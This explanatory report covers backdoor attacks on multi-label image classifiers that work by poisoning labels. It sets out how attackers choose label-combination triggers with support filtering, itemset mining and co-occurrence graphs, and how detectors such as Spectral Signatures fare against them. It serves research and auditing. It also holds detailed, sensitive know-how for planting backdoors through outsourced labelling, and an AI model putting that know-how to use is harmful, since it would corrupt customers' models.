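# Label combinations as backdoor triggers in multi-label datasets: how they are searched for, chosen and detected

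## Multi-label datasets and backdoors planted through labels

In a multi-label dataset, one image or text can have several labels. A photograph of a cat and a dog can be labeled with both animals, whereas a single-label dataset would allow only one. Developers use multi-label data to train models that tag photographs, find objects in them or sort documents by topic. Such a model predicts whether each category on a fixed list is present.

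Researchers usually write an image's annotation over K categories as a vector of K entries, where an entry is 1 if the image contains the corresponding category and 0 if it does not. *Clean-Image Backdoor* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its attack with a street scene that shows a pedestrian, a car, a bus, a traffic light and a handbag, but no truck. The scene's annotation over the six categories (person, car, bus, truck, traffic light, handbag) is (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1).

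Most research on label-only attacks against multi-label data uses two public benchmarks. Pascal VOC comes from an object recognition challenge and has 20 categories, including person, car and dog. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, by Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues, describes its classification task as deciding whether an image contains an object of a given class. Locating the object is a separate detection task. The 2007 and 2012 editions hold roughly 9,900 and 11,000 images. MS-COCO (Microsoft's Common Objects in Context) is larger, with 80 categories and about 122,000 images. With COCO's categories, the annotation of the street scene is a vector of five ones and 75 zeros.

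The entries of these vectors depend on one another. AI Singapore's *Clean-image Backdoor*, a plain-language account of the attack, gives the example of a street crossing, where a car becomes more likely once a model has recognised a traffic light and a pedestrian, while a handbag remains fairly unlikely. Early systems treated a multi-label problem as separate yes-or-no problems. Later ones became more accurate by modelling the links between labels, for instance with a graph whose edges join related categories. A model that learns these links from its training labels can also learn false ones.

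### Triggers, targets and how to score an attack

A backdoor is a hidden association that an attacker plants in a model. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs but gives an output the attacker chose when a particular condition, the trigger, is met. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses BadNets as the standard example. Its designers stamped a small visible patch on a few training images and gave those images a false label. After training, the patch alone was enough to make the model output that label.

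In the attacks covered here, the trigger is the presence of every category in a chosen label combination, such as person, car and traffic light, rather than a patch. The image may contain other objects too. The target label is the one the attacker wants the model to drop, add or replace when the combination is present. In the street scene, dropping the traffic light changes the annotation from (1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1) to (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1). Adding a truck that does not exist gives (1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1), and replacing the car with a truck gives (1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1). Chen and colleagues call these object disappearing, object appearing and object misclassification. In object disappearing, the target label, here the traffic light, is also part of the trigger.

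The poisoning rate is the share of training examples whose labels the attacker has changed, but papers differ in which examples they count in the total. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) counts only the images outside the target class. On CIFAR-10, a single-label benchmark with 50,000 training images in ten equal classes, its rate of 0.5 percent means 225 changed labels, or 0.45 percent of the training set. The difference is small here but grows as the target class takes up more of the data.

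The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of test inputs containing the trigger on which the model gives the attacker's output. Even a model with no backdoor can have an ASR above zero, because it makes some of the same mistakes. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026), a paper on auditing training labels, measured this baseline by training a model on correct labels. The model classified 0.1 percent of triggered trucks as deer and 6.1 percent of triggered dogs as cats. The baseline can be much higher in multi-label work. On the MS-COCO images that contain a person, a car and a traffic light, Chen and colleagues found that one clean model, ML-Decoder, already made the attacker's error 9.6 percent of the time, and another, ML-GCN, 36.6 percent of the time. They therefore counted success only on images that the clean model had got right. This removes the baseline errors, but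 it also excludes the hardest images, which for ML-GCN are more than a third of the total.

Accuracy on ordinary inputs is scored separately, using mean average precision (mAP). For each category, one ranks the test images by the model's confidence that the category is present and computes average precision, which is high when the images that contain the category rank highest. mAP is the mean of these scores over all categories, so it can hide a large drop in one of them. If average precision for traffic lights fell by 16 points and nothing else changed, mAP would fall by only 0.2 points over the 80 categories of MS-COCO. The same drop in one of Pascal VOC's 20 categories would lower mAP by 0.8 points. For this reason, some papers also report source-class mAP, which is the same score restricted to the category that the attack makes the model miss or mislabel.

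### What a labelling provider can and cannot do

Large datasets need a great deal of hand labelling, which developers often buy from outside. Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023), in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, cite ImageNet, for which anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk labelled more than 14 million images. Chen and colleagues assume the attacker is a company that sells such labelling. It receives the images and returns false annotations for a small part of the training set.

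The provider cannot alter images or add new ones to the training set. It does not know which model or loss function the customer will use, and it does not take part in training. Xu and colleagues adopt the same limits and let the attacker view either all or only part of the training set.

A labelling provider cannot add images, so it can relabel only those in which the chosen combination already occurs. The poisoning rate therefore cannot exceed the combination's support, the share of training examples that carry all of its labels. For person, car and traffic light in MS-COCO, that share is about 1.5 percent. An attacker who stamps patches on pictures, by contrast, can stamp as many as the plan requires. Chen and colleagues also tested an attack that adds images. They pasted television sets onto photographs of cars from VOC 2012 and labelled the results "tvmonitor" only, planting a trigger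 that hardly ever occurs in real photographs. An attacker who can add images can choose almost any combination.

Chen and colleagues argue that customers would find it hard to tell the false labels from ordinary mistakes, and cite an estimate that 30 percent of a Google dataset of emotions in text is mislabelled. This is true of a single image, where a missing traffic light label may only be an annotator's mistake. The argument is weaker for the dataset as a whole, because careless omissions occur in all sorts of scenes, while the provider's occur in scenes that contain one particular combination. An auditor can look for that pattern.

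The attacker may not need to do anything at test time. Any image containing the right objects triggers the backdoor, whatever their size or position, and an ordinary street scene can contain them. This makes the attack easy to use, but the backdoor can also go off in front of the model's owner, which would almost never happen with a secret patch.

### Four kinds of poisoning that are easy to confuse

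Clean-image and clean-label backdoors are easy to confuse. In a clean-image backdoor, the attacker changes only the labels and leaves every training image as it was. In a clean-label backdoor, the attacker changes images but leaves their labels correct. Abbasi and colleagues cite as an example of the latter a 2019 method by Turner, Tsipras and Madry, who altered training images with small perturbations or a generative model, so that anyone checking the labels against the images would find nothing wrong. The same check could in principle expose a clean-image backdoor.

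| Attack | Changes training images | Changes training labels | Effect on the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-altering backdoor, such as BadNets | Yes | Yes | Attacker's output when the trigger is present |
| Clean-label backdoor | Yes | No | Attacker's output when the trigger is present |
| Clean-image backdoor | No | Yes | Attacker's output when the trigger is present |
| Label flipping | No | Yes | Lower accuracy, with no trigger |

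A "clean-image" attack leaves the training images unaltered, but it may still alter the test image. Jha and colleagues corrupt only labels during training, yet their attacker stamps a pattern on the picture at test time. *Clean-image Backdoor Attacks* (2024) allows either a slight change to the test image or no change if the image already triggers the backdoor. When the trigger is a label combination, a suitable photograph needs no retouching in training or at test time.

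Label flipping, like a clean-image backdoor, changes only the labels, but with the cruder aim of making the model less accurate. Studies that cover both kinds of attack score them differently. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) reports an attack success rate only for its backdoor, since flipped labels leave no trigger to test. The two attacks are harder to distinguish when the trigger is a label combination than when it is a patch. Relabelling every scene with a person, a car and a traffic light amounts to label flipping confined to one kind of scene. It is a backdoor because the attacker knows in advance which scenes the model will get wrong and how, and can stage such a scene.

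### From composite triggers to poisoned labels

Ordinary objects were proposed as triggers before the label-only attack. A patch trigger becomes an unusually strong feature of the target class, which backdoor scanners can detect. To avoid this, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, made a trigger from things the model could already recognize. In their face-recognition example, the model identifies persons A and B correctly when either appears alone, but reports person C when both are in view.

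Photographs of two chosen people together are rare, so Lin and colleagues made their own with what they call a mixer. For large face pictures, it cut out one face and pasted it beside another. For the tiny images of CIFAR-10, it joined half of one picture to half of another, but the model could then learn the seam between the halves, rather than the objects, as the trigger. To prevent this, they also trained the model on correctly labeled pictures joined from two images of the same class, so that the seam alone no longer predicted the label.

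In the CIFAR-10 experiment, where an aeroplane joined to a car had to be classified as a bird, the extra pictures made the attack less successful but harder to detect. Without the extra pictures, the attack succeeded 98.4 percent of the time, but a scanner called ABS reconstructed a trigger that worked on every benign input it tried. With them, the attack succeeded 80.8 percent of the time, and the best trigger ABS could reconstruct worked on 22 percent of inputs, slightly less than the 24 percent for a clean model. However, *The "Beatrix" Resurrections* (2022) tested a newer detector on the same backdoor, and it identified "bird" as the infected class.

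Chen and colleagues wrote that this work and related attacks all required changes to images. That is true of the composite attacks on classifiers, but not of all those on object detectors. Detection datasets contain many scenes with several objects, so Lin and colleagues could use 836 unaltered MS-COCO images, about 0.7 percent of the training data, as their poisoned examples. One trigger was a person holding an umbrella overhead, which made the model falsely detect a traffic light. Unaltered photographs worked somewhat better than mixed ones, with attack scores of 0.769 and 0.727 out of 1.

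Lin's attacker controlled training. The customer outsourced it and received a finished model, so the attacker could set the mix of examples and adjust the loss function. Chen and colleagues' attacker only returns a file of annotations and never touches the model, yet they reported success rates of up to 98.2 percent on MS-COCO, taking the highest value reached at any point in training. They also applied the method to text, using newswire stories from the Reuters collection RCV1, where a story can have several of 103 topics.

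Others then applied label-only poisoning to data with one label per image. Jha and colleagues found that Chen and colleagues' method was much weaker on such data, and replaced its fixed relabelling rule with an optimisation that decides which labels to change. Label combinations are available as triggers only in multi-label data, where the attacker must choose among many.

With 80 categories there are 2⁸⁰ possible sets of labels, around 10²⁴. Most never occur in a photograph, and nobody could train a model on each of the rest, so whether a combination can work as a trigger has to be judged from the distribution of annotations. Chen and colleagues do this by filtering combinations by length and support. The number of combinations to filter depends on the dataset. Lin and colleagues report an average of 7.7 objects per image for MS-COCO and 2.3 for Pascal VOC.

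The choice of combination also affects how likely someone is to notice the attack. A more common combination gives the model more examples from which to learn the false rule, but it also puts more false labels in the file and causes the finished model to make errors in more ordinary scenes. If the provider relabels every image that contains the combination, as Chen and colleagues do, the disappearing attack removes the combination from the annotations entirely, while its objects remain in the pictures.

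## Narrowing the space of label combinations

Chen and colleagues present their trigger search as Algorithm 1 in an appendix. The attacker supplies the annotated training set, a maximum length L, and the two ends, α and β, of the support window, the range in which a combination's support must lie. The algorithm returns a single combination. It needs correct annotations, so a dishonest labelling provider has to label the images properly before deciding which labels to falsify.

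### The three steps of Algorithm 1

The algorithm first discards every combination of more than L labels, partly because long combinations do not occur. No image in MS-COCO has more than 18 categories, so any set of 19 has a support of zero. But the 80 categories still form about 5 × 10¹⁷ combinations of 18 labels or fewer, so L has to be far smaller. Chen and colleagues also found that shorter triggers worked better, and they settled on two labels for Pascal VOC and three for MS-COCO.

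Next, the algorithm computes the support of each remaining combination and discards those whose support falls outside the window. Chen and colleagues describe this step as finding an appropriate poisoning rate.

Their relabelling procedure, Algorithm 2, changes every image that contains the trigger, so the poisoning rate equals the support. A labelling provider cannot add images, so it can raise the rate only by choosing a more common combination.

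The provider could lower the rate by relabelling only some of the matching images. But the model would then also train on the untouched images, whose correct labels contradict the false rule. Relabelling half the images with a common combination would therefore probably work less well than relabelling all the images with a combination that is half as common.

The lower threshold, α, removes combinations too rare to teach the model the false rule, and the upper one, β, removes those common enough for the customer to notice. Chen and colleagues' trigger for Pascal VOC, person and car, gave a poisoning rate of 5 percent. For MS-COCO, they say 280 images are roughly 0.35 percent of the training set, which implies about 80,000 training images. The 1.5 percent rate of their MS-COCO trigger therefore means about 1,200 false annotations.

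Finally, the attacker picks the combination that would do the most damage in the intended setting. The pseudocode leaves this choice to the attacker's judgement, represented by a function named "Adversary" that takes the surviving candidates and the scenario as inputs.

### How many combinations there are to count

As printed, Algorithm 1 cannot run on MS-COCO. It first fills the candidate set with every possible combination, and only then removes the long ones. At a billion combinations per second, filling the set with all 2⁸⁰ would take about 38 million years. Pascal VOC's 20 categories form only about a million combinations, so the algorithm would run on that dataset as written.

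A program can generate only the combinations of at most L labels, instead of listing every combination and deleting the long ones. With K categories, the number of these combinations is C(K, 1) + ... + C(K, L), where the binomial coefficient C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k categories. For MS-COCO and a maximum length of three, there are 80 single labels, 3,160 pairs and 82,160 triples, a total of 85,400. The table shows how the total grows with L for three datasets that Chen and colleagues used, including RCV1, the collection of newswire stories.

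| Maximum length L | Pascal VOC, 20 categories | MS-COCO, 80 categories | RCV1, 103 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 210 | 3,240 | 5,356 |
| 3 | 1,350 | 85,400 | 182,207 |
| 4 | 6,195 | 1,666,980 | 4,603,482 |
| 5 | 21,699 | 25,706,996 | 92,144,727 |
| 6 | 60,459 | 326,207,196 | 1,521,985,062 |
| No limit | 1,048,575 | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 1.0 × 10³¹ |

An ordinary computer can count every pair and triple of labels that occurs in a dataset. It reads the annotations once and, for each image, adds one to a counter for every pair and triple among the image's labels. Even the MS-COCO image with 18 categories contains only 153 pairs and 816 triples. Most images contain far fewer, and combinations that never occur don't need a counter.

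Direct counting requires a lot of computation when the combinations or the list of labels get longer. A dataset with 5,000 labels has about 21 billion possible triples. Data mining has had a standard solution for such cases since the 1990s.

### Why a minimum support prunes and a maximum does not

Frequent-itemset mining began with retailers who wanted to know which products customers bought together. *Fast Algorithms for Mining Association Rules* (Agrawal and Srikant, 1994) proposed Apriori, an algorithm that finds every set of products whose support, the share of sales that include the whole set, reaches a given minimum. Shops, like multi-label datasets, have too many possible combinations to check them all. Even a small supermarket sells thousands of products (Borgelt, 2012, *Frequent item set mining*), so nobody can generate every set of them and check its support.

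The methods work unchanged on labelled images if one treats each image as a basket and each label as a product. *Improved Multi-label Classification with Frequent Label-set Mining and Association* (Law and Ghosh, 2021) uses them to make classifiers more accurate. It finds labels that often occur together or are often absent together, and uses the resulting rules to adjust a classifier's uncertain predictions. For example, if a classifier gives a film a high score for "action" and a borderline score for "thriller", a rule linking the two genres raises the "thriller" score.

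This report infers a connection between Law and Ghosh's paper and Chen and colleagues' paper from a definition they share. Both divide the number of examples that carry every label in a set by the total number of examples. Law and Ghosh do not discuss backdoors, Chen and colleagues do not mention itemset mining, and no published source appears to connect the two papers.

The methods rely on the fact that adding a label to a combination never raises its support, so support(I) ≥ support(J) whenever a set J contains a smaller set I. For example, every image with a person, a car and a traffic light also contains a person and a car, so the triple cannot be more common than the pair. If a combination has support below α, so does every larger combination that contains it, and the search can skip those without counting them.

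If an MS-COCO category has a support below α, the search can skip the 79 pairs and 3,081 triples that include it. A pair below α rules out the 78 triples that contain it. If half of the 80 categories were too rare, the remaining 40 would form 10,660 pairs and triples, about an eighth of the original number.

β does not allow this kind of pruning. A combination that is too common may become rare enough once it gains another label, so the search has to go on past it. The inheritance runs the other way: if a combination's support is at or below β, so is that of every larger combination that contains it. A program should therefore use α to decide which branches to explore, and apply β only when it writes out the results.

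Standard software can already do most of this. *Mining Frequent Itemsets using the FP-Growth Algorithm*, a manual page for the open-source data mining library SPMF, describes settings for the minimum support and for the smallest and largest set size, which cover α and L. One sample command finds sets of two or three items that occur in at least 40 percent of the records. The page lists no maximum support setting, so a user would have to apply β to the output.

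### A search through 1,000 images

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images and five labels of interest. A person appears in 600 images, a car in 400, a traffic light in 120, a truck in 80 and a dog in 50. An attacker wants a trigger of two or three labels with a support of 3 to 8 percent, meaning that the labels appear together in 30 to 80 images.

Five labels form ten pairs and ten triples. The three pairs that join dog to a label other than person never occur, and neither do the six triples that include dog. The table lists the other 11 combinations. Twelve images contain all four labels other than dog, but a combination of four is too long for this search.

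| Combination | Images | Support | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| person + car | 250 | 25.0% | too common |
| car + traffic light | 90 | 9.0% | too common |
| person + traffic light | 70 | 7.0% | kept |
| car + truck | 60 | 6.0% | kept |
| person + truck | 40 | 4.0% | kept |
| person + dog | 40 | 4.0% | kept |
| traffic light + truck | 20 | 2.0% | too rare |
| person + car + traffic light | 60 | 6.0% | kept |
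| person + car + truck | 35 | 3.5% | kept |
| car + traffic light + truck | 18 | 1.8% | too rare |
| person + traffic light + truck | 14 | 1.4% | too rare |

Six of the 20 combinations remain. Person + car is far too common, with 250 images, but person + car + traffic light is kept because it appears in only 60.

Apriori reaches this result level by level. It first counts the five single labels and keeps all of them, because each occurs in at least 30 images. It then counts the ten pairs and keeps the six that meet the same threshold: person with each of the other four labels, car + traffic light, and car + truck.

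To build triples, the algorithm puts the labels in a fixed order, here from most to least common, and joins pairs that begin with the same label. This produces seven candidate triples. Before counting them, it deletes those that contain a pair below the minimum. It deletes person + traffic light + truck and car + traffic light + truck because traffic light + truck occurs in only 20 images, and three others because they pair dog with a label other than person. Only person + car + traffic light and person + car + truck remain, so the algorithm reads the annotations again to count two triples instead of ten.

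Eight combinations of two or three labels now meet the minimum. Applying β removes person + car and car + traffic light, which leaves the six in the table.

The result depends on when the program applies β. If it had applied β to the single labels, it would have removed person, car and traffic light, which are all above 8 percent. Only truck and dog would have remained, and they never occur together. If it had applied β to the pairs before building triples, it would have kept the four pairs but lost both triples, since each contains person + car.

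For large datasets, Law and Ghosh suggest keeping only labels of above-average frequency before the search starts, but this shortcut would also fail here. The average in the example is 250 images, so only person and car would pass, and β excludes the one pair they form. The shortcut suits a study of the strongest links between labels, whereas a search for triggers needs combinations of moderate support, which often pair a common label with a rare one.

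Borgelt considers Apriori mainly of historical interest, because newer algorithms are usually faster and need less memory. These algorithms finish one branch of the search before starting the next. One of them, Eclat, stores a list of the images that carry each label and finds the support of a combination by intersecting the lists. In the example, the list for car has 400 images and the list for traffic light has 120, with 90 images on both. Intersecting these 90 with the list for person leaves 60. Eclat runs fastest when it starts with the rarest labels, because an intersection can't be longer than the shortest list that goes into it.

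This method identifies the images as well as counting them, so the attacker knows which annotations to change and an auditor knows which images to inspect.

Another algorithm, FP-growth, avoids repeatedly building and testing candidates. Han, Pei and Yin (2000), in *Mining Frequent Patterns without Candidate Generation*, argued that this takes a lot of computation, especially when a dataset contains many or long patterns. FP-growth sorts the labels of each image from most to least common and stores them as a path in a tree, so that images with the same first labels share the start of a path. Each point on a path has a counter.

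In the example, the main path starts with person, whose counter is 600, and continues to car (250), traffic light (60) and truck (12). The 150 images with a car but no person start a second path, which continues to traffic light (30). To find the support of car + traffic light, the algorithm adds the counters of the two traffic light nodes that have a car node above them, 60 and 30, and gets 90.

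No algorithm can make the search fast if α is very low. Borgelt notes that the running time grows with the number of frequent sets, which is often so large that the output takes up more space than the data. This is less of a problem for a trigger search, because an attacker has little use for combinations that occur in only a few images, and L stops the search early.

Which combinations survive also depends on the window the attacker sets. With limits of 1 and 2 percent, none of the six would remain. The list would instead be car + traffic light + truck, person + traffic light + truck and possibly traffic light + truck, whose support is exactly at the upper limit, β. Chen and colleagues' text discards only combinations above β, which would keep this one, but their pseudocode, read strictly, also excludes a support equal to β. Algorithm 1 also sets no minimum length. Without the added requirement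 of at least two labels, dog alone, with a support of 5 percent, would pass the 3 to 8 percent window.

An attacker who sees only part of the training set, as Xu and colleagues allow, can only estimate each combination's support. If the 1,000 images were a random sample from a much larger dataset, the estimated support of person + car + truck would be 3.5 percent, with a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, so its true support could easily be below the 3 percent minimum. Combinations with estimated support near the middle of the window are safer choices, and a larger sample makes every estimate more precise.

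### What the counts leave out

Person + truck and person + dog each occur in 40 images, so Algorithm 1 treats them as equally good triggers. But support is counted from labels, which don't record the size, position or clarity of the objects. The trucks might fill half the frame while the dogs are small shapes in the background, and a model can't learn a rule that depends on the dog if it can't detect it.

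On Pascal VOC images that contain a person and a car, Chen and colleagues found that models trained on correct labels sometimes missed the car. ML-Decoder missed it in 9.4 percent of these images in the 2007 edition and 10.4 percent in the 2012 edition, while ML-GCN missed it in 23.6 and 27.8 percent. Some of these cars are presumably small or partly hidden, though the models' limits also play a part. If the training images are similar, some of the relabelled examples will do little to teach the false rule, and the support will overstate how many useful examples the attacker has.

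The filters also evaluate each combination separately, although many candidates share images. The attacker therefore has fewer distinct options than there are candidates. In the worked example, 60 of the 70 images with a person and a traffic light also contain a car, so choosing the pair instead of the triple as the trigger would add only ten images. Likewise, 35 of the 40 images with a person and a truck also contain a car. The support of the six candidates adds up to 305 images, but they cover only 161 different ones.

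Itemset mining has two ways of shortening such a list. One keeps only maximal sets, which are frequent sets that no larger frequent set contains. In the example, these are person + dog, person + car + traffic light and person + car + truck. Borgelt explains that the maximal sets show which smaller sets are frequent, but not their exact support. An attacker using this list would also miss pairs such as person + car, which may be better triggers because they are shorter.

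The other way is to keep only closed sets, meaning those whose support falls whenever a label is added. This loses no information, but it would not shorten the list in the example, where every added label lowers the count. It would help with data whose labels form a hierarchy, as the Reuters topics in RCV1 do. Chen and colleagues chose M141, M14 and MCAT as their trigger there. M141 is a subdivision of M14, which belongs to the broad markets category MCAT. If the annotations follow the hierarchy throughout, every story labeled M141 also has the other two labels, so the combination is equivalent to M141 alone. The attack succeeded 91.6 percent of the time, but this may be weak evidence about triggers that require several independent labels.

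The last step of Algorithm 1 depends entirely on human judgement. Chen and colleagues call it task-specific and give the example of self-driving cars, where an error involving a pedestrian, a car and a traffic light could do serious harm. The same error would hardly matter in software that sorts holiday photographs. Agrawal and Srikant met the same difficulty with shopping data. A system for finding useful patterns needs human guidance because usefulness often depends on the application. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) replaces part of this judgement with scores from a co-occurrence graph, but the scores reflect how widely and how often an object appears with others, not the harm an error would cause.

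Even an attacker with a clear scenario has to guess how often the combination will appear once the model is in use. A dataset of photographs from the web may contain few trucks at traffic lights, while a camera on a delivery route records many. The damage depends on how often the combination appears in use, but α and β apply to its frequency in the dataset. Algorithm 1 assesses damage only after applying both filters, so it would discard traffic light + truck in the worked example, however dangerous an error there might be.

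An auditor can run the same search, but the labels may already be false. The auditor also does not know which scenario the attacker had in mind, and a combination that looks harmless for one use of the model may be the trigger for another, so the third step cannot be used to shorten the list of candidates.

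## Choosing triggers by co-occurrence graphs and object positions

Support filtering uses only the number of images that contain a combination. Annotations also show how many other categories an object appears with and, in detection datasets, where each object is in the image. Two groups of researchers have used this information to choose triggers.

### Objects that appear with many others

*Finding Naturally Occurring Physical Backdoors in Image Datasets* (Wenger, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2022) aimed to make physical backdoors easier to study. Their trigger is a real object in front of the camera, not a pattern added to the picture later. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) had tested seven everyday objects as triggers, but the researchers spent months taking about 3,000 photographs. Wenger and colleagues suspected that public datasets already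 contained suitable photographs and that only the labels would have to change. They first released the work as *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, also the name of their published code.

The trigger is a single object, such as a pair of jeans. The attacker picks several categories that often appear with jeans, for example guitars, motorcycles and horses. Photographs of these without jeans keep their correct labels, while those with jeans all get the same false label. The trained model should then recognise a guitar when there are no jeans in the photograph but give the attacker's label when there are. Since every poisoned photograph shows jeans and an object from one of the chosen categories, the trigger amounts to a set of label pairs that all include jeans.

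To find such objects, Wenger and colleagues turn the dataset into a graph. Each category is a vertex, and an edge joins two categories that share at least a minimum number of images, which was 15 in the main experiments. The weight of the edge is the number of shared images. A useful trigger has many edges, so that it can poison several categories, and heavy ones, so that each category has enough poisoned examples. The researchers look for both properties with four centrality indices, which are standard measures of a vertex's importance:

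- Degree is the number of edges at a vertex. The weighted version adds up their weights.
- Betweenness is high for a vertex that lies on many of the shortest paths between other vertices. For vertex i it is the sum of σⱼₖ(i)/σⱼₖ over all pairs j and k, where σⱼₖ is the number of shortest paths between j and k, and σⱼₖ(i) is the number of those that pass through i.
- Closeness is 1/Σⱼ d(i, j), where d(i, j) is the number of steps from i to j.
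- Eigenvector centrality is high for a vertex whose neighbours also score highly. It satisfies cᵢ = (1/λ) Σⱼ Aᵢⱼcⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is 1 if an edge joins i and j and 0 otherwise, and λ is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix A. The weighted version puts the edge weights in A.

The invented 1,000-image dataset from the support filtering example above can also illustrate these scores. With a minimum of 30 shared images per edge, its graph has six edges: person–car (250), car–traffic light (90), person–traffic light (70), car–truck (60), person–truck (40) and person–dog (40). Traffic light and truck share only 20 images, so no edge joins them.

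| Category | Degree | Weighted degree | Betweenness | Closeness | Eigenvector (person = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4 | 400 | 3.5 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Car | 3 | 400 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Traffic light | 2 | 160 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Truck | 2 | 100 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Dog | 1 | 40 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.37 |

Person comes first on every index except weighted degree, where it ties with car. Car has fewer partners but shares more images with them on average. Weighted closeness is harder to interpret. Wenger and colleagues describe it as using the sum of the edge weights along a path as the distance. If those weights are plain image counts, two objects that often appear together are far apart, which is the opposite of what a trigger search needs.

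### Choosing the categories to poison

The attacker next decides which of the trigger's neighbours to poison, excluding any that share too few images with the trigger. The remaining neighbours can cause problems if they often appear together. For instance, if many photographs of umbrellas and jeans also contain a scarf, the model may link the false label to the scarf instead of the jeans.

Wenger and colleagues therefore look for a maximum independent set, the largest set of neighbours with no edges between them. No known algorithm can find one quickly in every graph, so they run a faster approximate search several times.

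Suppose the attacker in the example chooses car as the trigger. Its neighbours are person, traffic light and truck. Person has an edge to both of the others, but traffic light and truck have no edge between them, so those two form the largest independent set. The attacker would relabel the 90 images that show a car with a traffic light and the 60 that show a car with a truck, which makes 132 images because 18 are in both groups. Traffic light and truck can appear together in these 18 images without having an edge because their overlap is below the minimum.

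The model also needs correctly labelled examples without the trigger. Wenger and colleagues kept a trigger only if it could poison at least five categories, each with at least 50 images that contained the trigger and 200 that did not. Traffic light and truck would meet the 50-image minimum but not the 200-image one, because only 30 of the traffic lights and 20 of the trucks appear without a car. Support filtering has no equivalent check, so it could select a trigger that leaves the model few correctly labelled images of the objects without the trigger.

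Wenger and colleagues also excluded people and body parts, because these often get into photographs by accident and would set off the backdoor. This would rule out person in the example and the person-and-car trigger that Chen and colleagues used on Pascal VOC. They kept jeans and glasses on the list, although these also appear in many photographs of people.

### Triggers in ImageNet and Open Images

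Wenger and colleagues searched ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes and 1.3 million training images, and Open Images, which has 483 classes and 1.7 million. Open Images already had human-verified multi-label annotations. ImageNet normally has one label per image, so the researchers used an object recognition model to find the other objects.

Each index yielded between 3 and 15 usable triggers in ImageNet and between 2 and 9 in Open Images. Most indices gave similar objects, though closeness gave few triggers in Open Images. The top triggers by betweenness were jeans, chain-link fences and doormats in ImageNet, and wheels, jeans and chairs in Open Images.

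For the main attack tests, the researchers built small single-label datasets of about ten classes around these triggers and poisoned 20 percent of the training data. They then fine-tuned a ResNet50 image classifier pretrained on ImageNet. The table gives its accuracy on images without the trigger and the attack success rate (ASR), both in percent.

| Training data | Open Images: accuracy | Open Images: ASR | ImageNet: accuracy | ImageNet: ASR |
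|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 79 | 0 | 81 | 0 |
| Central trigger, no independent set | 58 | 63 | 59 | 71 |
| Central trigger and independent set | 72 | 68 | 70 | 58 |

Choosing an independent set improved accuracy on both datasets. It raised the attack success rate on Open Images but lowered it by 13 points on ImageNet. Separating the categories therefore seems more useful for keeping the model accurate than for strengthening the backdoor.

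The remaining loss of accuracy was 7 points on Open Images and 11 on ImageNet. Wenger and colleagues describe this as small, but a customer with a clean model for comparison would notice either loss. An earlier hand-photographed dataset did better at the same poisoning rate, with 89 percent accuracy and an ASR of 84 percent, but it had only nine classes of household objects, and its trigger was a bright sticker that looked the same in every picture.

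The choice of index mattered less than one might expect. None was best throughout, although betweenness gave the most consistent results on the two collections. With jeans as the trigger in Open Images, the ASR varied by network, from 61 percent for Inception to 75 percent for ResNet. When the researchers added ten unpoisoned classes to the jeans dataset, accuracy was 69 percent and the ASR was 63 percent.

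These results apply more to someone who assembles a dataset than to a dishonest labelling provider. Wenger and colleagues reached a poisoning rate of 20 percent by selecting a few thousand images from more than a million. A provider cannot do this because it has to return labels for every image the customer sends. Chen and colleagues' trigger for MS-COCO allowed a rate of only 1.5 percent, and Wenger and colleagues found that the ASR fell as they lowered the rate.

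They also considered using two objects together as the trigger, which is closer to the label combinations of Chen and colleagues. They reported that 88 percent of 625 pairings among 25 leading triggers had more than 30 poisonable classes in common. But 25 objects form 300 distinct pairs, so the total of 625 evidently counts each pair twice and includes each object paired with itself. They did not report training a model on a two-object trigger.

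Shared classes also don't prove that any image contains the whole combination. Tigers may appear behind fences and on websites without any picture showing all three. The graph records only pairs, which don't determine how often three labels occur together. In the invented dataset, person and traffic light share 70 images, person and truck 40, and traffic light and truck 20. Based on these counts and the totals for each label, all three could appear together in 0 to 20 images. The actual number is 14, but finding it requires counting the triples directly.

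A later paper, *Versatile Backdoor Attack with Visible, Semantic, Sample-specific and Compatible Triggers* (2023), uses a large language model to help choose the trigger object and a generative model to insert it into the images. The attacker therefore doesn't need photographs that already contain the trigger, which greatly widens the choice of triggers. However, the method requires altering the images, which a labelling provider may not be able to do.

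### Five defences against object triggers

Wenger and colleagues tried five defences on the models they had trained with the six leading triggers. The percentages below measure different things, so they cannot be used to rank the defences.

| Defence | What it examines | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Reconstructs a possible trigger for each label | Flagged the correct target label in 16% of models |
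| Activation Clustering | Groups training examples by the model's internal activity | Found 9.7% of poisoned images |
| Spectral Signatures | Looks for outliers in the model's internal features | Found 65.0% of poisoned images |
| STRIP | Perturbs an input and watches how the prediction changes | Found 4.0% of poisoned images |
| SentiNet, in part | Maps the image regions that drive a prediction | Highlighted the trigger in 56.9% of images |

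When the researchers deleted the images that Spectral Signatures had flagged and retrained the model, the ASR fell by only 4 percent on average, even though the method looks effective in the table. Enough poisoned images remained for the model to learn the backdoor.

The SentiNet result is a best case because Wenger and colleagues specified which images contained the trigger and which label was the target. SentiNet's code was not public, so they tested only the part that maps important regions. Two of the researchers then inspected 25 images per model and counted a success if either saw any part of the trigger highlighted. The success rate was 82.6 percent for chairs and 28.0 percent for wheels.

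Activation Clustering and Spectral Signatures both examine a model that has already learned the false labels. In a 2026 test with a different attack on CIFAR-10, *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* found that relying on such a model could severely weaken a defence. One check was little better than chance on that model's features but very accurate on features from an encoder that had never seen the labels.

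### Turning a position into a trigger

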